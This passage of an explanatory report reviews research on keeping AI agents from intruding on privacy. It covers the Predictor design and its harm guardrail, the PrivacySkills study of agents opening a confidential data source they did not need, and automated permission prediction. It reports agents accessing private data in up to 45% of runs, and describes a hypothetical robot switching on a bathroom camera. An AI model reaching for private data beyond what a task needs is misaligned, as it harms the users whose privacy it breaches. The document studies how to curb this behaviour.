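In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the answering part, which they call the *Predictor*, in more detail. They train it on a fixed set of statements that separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training never favors a version of the Predictor for the effects its answers would have. It therefore doesn't reward the Predictor for influencing which data people collect next, since those data aren't part of the current training run.

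The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Researchers group Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short once C exists, so the argument depends on both numbers being small. Researchers cannot compute either number directly in practice.

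To show why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor checking a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm requires 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any one of these errors and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They stress that the figure is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single mistaken belief could cause thousands of related errors, so assuming independence could make R look smaller than it is.

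The theorem is also about harms that require many coordinated errors, but filming one resident requires a single error. The paper does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

However, choosing an experiment is itself an action. A Predictor can calculate that the bathroom camera would provide 0.72 bits of information, but something has to decide whether to switch it on. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit developing the design, says that separate code handles searching and tool use. If that code always picks the most informative experiment, the whole system will behave like an information-seeking agent, and the results can enter the data for the next training run. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems from other developers that already design experiments, run them and use the results to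 start again.

The separation is still useful because people can read and replace a rule such as "choose the experiment with the highest information gain", which is much harder when an agent has learned the rule in training. The design also has a guardrail that blocks an output if the Predictor estimates that it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much. Switching on the camera after a bathroom sound would raise the probability of filming a resident without permission from zero to 69%. A strict guardrail would block this if the designers had listed such filming as a harm, but it wouldn't help if they hadn't.

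So the objection refutes the idea that an AI can do experimental science without anything acting, but it doesn't refute the design itself. Bengio and colleagues say that their proof doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor. The case for the design is also still theoretical. They specify what the sorting of claims from facts must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the main components at scale.

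### Instructions and labels for language-model agents

Companies already use language-model agents that search and act, so they need measures that work with existing AI. The easiest is to tell the agent which sources are intrusive and ask it to avoid them. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacySkills*, tested how well this works when an agent doesn't need the intrusive source.

They wrote 55 fictional tasks, five for each of 11 kinds of personal information, such as health, finances and location. Each task lacked one fact, which the agent could get in three ways. To book a ride from an airport, for example, it could ask the user for the terminal, check a public flight-tracking page, or open the user's private travel account, which also held passport details. All three gave the same answer, and the agent saw a description of each before choosing.

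The researchers tested five open-weight models, with 3,300 completed runs for each model in each condition. Agents used the confidential source at least once in 30% of runs on average, ranging from 10% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 45% for Google's Gemma 4.

When the agent couldn't reach the user, the average rose to 45%, even though the public source still worked. The differences between models also nearly disappeared, with every model between 42% and 49%. OpenAI's model had seemed cautious mainly because it relied on the user alone in 58% of its runs. Telling the agents that a request was urgent made no difference, but they never faced a real delay because the sources always responded immediately.

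In the runs where Gemma 4 used an outside source, it opened the confidential one 47% of the time, which is close to chance. This looks more like indifference between two equally effective sources than a desire for private data.

The researchers then tried two kinds of guidance. One was an instruction to protect the user's privacy and prefer the least intrusive source that was sufficient. The other was a label beside each source, rating its intrusiveness as "minimal" for asking the user, "low" for the public source and "extreme" for the confidential one. The last three columns show the change in confidential use, in percentage points:

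| Model | No guidance | Instruction | Labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 45% | −0.1 | −3.6 | −17.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 37% | +2.7 | −5.2 | −14.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 32% | −6.1 | −13.3 | −21.7 |
| Nemotron Cascade 2 | 25% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −13.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10% | −1.9 | −6.7 | −8.3 |
| Average | 30% | −1.1 | −7.3 | −15.1 |

The instruction asked agents to choose a less intrusive source, whereas the one in Zhang and colleagues' tests mainly warned against exposing data, but it still barely helped by itself. Labels helped more, and combining them with the instruction halved the use of confidential information. This may be because the label identifies the intrusive source and the instruction gives the agent a reason to avoid it.

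To check that the labels weren't just reminding agents about privacy, the researchers kept the instruction but swapped the highest and lowest labels. Average confidential use rose from 15% to 34%, so the agents were responding to the ranking. Compared with the instruction alone, the wrong labels raised confidential use by gpt-oss-120b from 8% to 18% but hardly affected Gemma 4. For models that rely on labels, a developer who marks an intrusive tool as harmless could cause more confidential use than if there were no labels.

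Half of the unnecessary access remained under the best guidance, in tasks where the agent would have lost nothing by avoiding it. Biéchy and colleagues tested the guidance only when the user was available, so the study doesn't show whether it would work in the condition where agents intruded most. The tasks were synthetic, and the results may depend on how the labels were worded and how the agents accessed their tools.

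### Deciding what an agent may open

Other software can block an agent from reading a file even if the agent ignores advice not to, but it is hard to decide which files to block. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the methods used on phones don't carry over well. A phone app can ask for permission when the user installs it, because its developer knows what data it will need. An agent often learns what data it needs only during a task, and it may need so many pieces that users would get tired of approving each one.

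One proposal is a separate program that learns what each user would allow and answers on the user's behalf. Its training data came from 205 people, who said which data they would let an assistant share in various situations. Each person's choices were fairly consistent within a context and often similar to other people's, so the program combined a user's own past decisions with those of similar users.

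It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, or 94.4% if it answered only when it was confident. With no history for a user, its accuracy was 66.9%, and adding decisions from one to four earlier requests raised that by 10.8%.

These predictions are good but not yet accurate enough to be reliable protection. If a task needs five separate decisions and the errors are independent, the program gets all five right only 45% of the time at the lower accuracy and 75% at the higher. Wu and colleagues also found that participants often allowed too much or too little, so a program that copies their choices will copy some of their mistakes.

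Predicting that someone would agree isn't the same as getting their agreement. The difference may not matter much for a delivery address, where a wrong guess is easy to correct. Before using the bathroom camera, the robot should ask the resident, and the software that controls the camera should keep it off until the resident agrees.
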